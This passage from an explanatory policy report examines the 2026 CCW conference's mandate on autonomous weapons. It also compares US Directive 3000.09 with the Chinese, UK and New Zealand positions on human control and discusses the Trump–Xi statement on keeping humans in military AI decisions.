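The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. In September, governments were already far apart on the second point. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that another round of deliberation would solve nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm. When Türkiye accepted the report, it repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

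The conference ended on 21 November without a treaty mandate. Løvold reported that it decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

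Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That would very probably have been enough in a vote among the convention's 128 parties, but it was not enough under the consensus rule. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the large arms producers whose opposition weakened the agreement.

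Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate diluted.

The group's mandate has progressed somewhat since 2023, when its task was to formulate elements of an instrument. It now has to write the instrument itself, with an end date. But the states that removed clauses in September can do so again, and in 2028 they can insist that whatever remains should not be binding. Before then, supporters of a treaty face an awkward choice between a weak text, which is easier to make binding, and a strong one, which might survive only as a set of recommendations.

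Governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then agree on firm rules without every state's consent. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive, and it would be unlikely to join such a treaty. Judging by its position in November, the United States would also be unlikely to join. The rules would then bind many states but not some of those most likely to use the weapons.

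### The American directive

In the meantime, the most detailed published rules are national. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, covers several measures that caused trouble in Geneva:

- **Area and duration.** The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that are consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input from the operator.
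- **Testing.** The weapon must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures.
- **Deactivation and training.** Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off.

The directive sets no general ban on weapons that target people and no general limit on the number of strikes. The exemption from the two senior approvals, before development and before fielding, does not cover defensive guns that select people as targets, so the garrison with the fenced perimeter would need both approvals for its automatic gun. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these approvals, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

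Sari notes that the directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Any assessment the directive reserves to the operator must therefore be made by a person. In Geneva, delegations spent days debating whether to put "human" before "control".

The directive also requires AI in these weapons to follow the department's ethical principles, which include being "traceable" and "reliable". The United States had nevertheless wanted to delete the subparagraph on such qualities from the group's text. The Pentagon interprets its own directive and can grant waivers from it, whereas other states could cite an international text against the United States. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records an earlier American complaint that states interpret "human control" and similar phrases differently. The difference between the two positions shows that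 the United States considers at least some of these qualities practical to require and mostly resists being held to them by others.

The US government ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, so the 2023 rules may not describe future American practice. Neither foreign governments nor the defence committees of Congress have to approve the changes, although a law of December 2023 requires the secretary of defence to notify the committees within thirty days of making them. The revision could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but make it much weaker by removing the two senior approvals and the rule that a weapon must stop or consult its operator when it cannot stay within the intended time and area.

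### China, the United Kingdom and New Zealand

China has no publicly known counterpart to the American directive. Its clearest statement, a working paper it gave the expert group in 2022, divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout their mission, cannot be terminated, have indiscriminate effects, and can learn and expand their functions beyond what people expect. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

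If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, almost no weapons qualify. An abort link would take the roadside munition out of the category, even if the link failed in practice. The description of acceptable weapons is much stricter. It excludes an underwater weapon that is out of contact, because no one can suspend it. Many weapons would fit neither description, and China's paper gives little guidance on those.

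*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Real-time supervision can meet this requirement, but so can setting the weapon's operating parameters beforehand. The policy therefore allows both a naval gun and a munition confined to a particular area, and under it the amount of involvement depends on the case. As a party to Additional Protocol I, the United Kingdom has a treaty duty to conduct legal reviews. In September 2026 it asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", without saying whether the instrument should be binding.

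Under a policy adopted in 2021, New Zealand's government seeks a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal or ethical requirements, and regulating the others. It has reason to want both parts, because its two frigates carry the Phalanx gun, which its navy could keep under most of the treaties that states have proposed. New Zealand is not a major maker of autonomous weapons, so the policy would have little effect unless other states agreed to it.

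These policies overlap more than the arguments in Geneva make it seem. All four governments say that people must have some role in the use of autonomous weapons, and none requires a person to approve every strike by every weapon. They disagree about who should be able to enforce that role. New Zealand would let other states hold it to a binding rule, while the United States has written more detailed instructions for its own forces but reserves the right to change them.

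### The understanding between Trump and Xi

The United States and China, the two largest military powers, may also have agreed on human control. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

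Without written terms, neither army has anything specific to apply. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, or only that a person activated the weapon, as happens with every autonomous weapon described here. The Chinese wording sounds stricter but does not mention particular weapons or decisions.

Presidents Biden and Xi reached an earlier, narrower and clearer agreement in November 2024. They affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House account of their meeting. That agreement also had no verification, but it specified which decision a person had to make. A comparable agreement on autonomous weapons would have to specify whether a person must decide on the individual target, the type of target or the release of the weapon.
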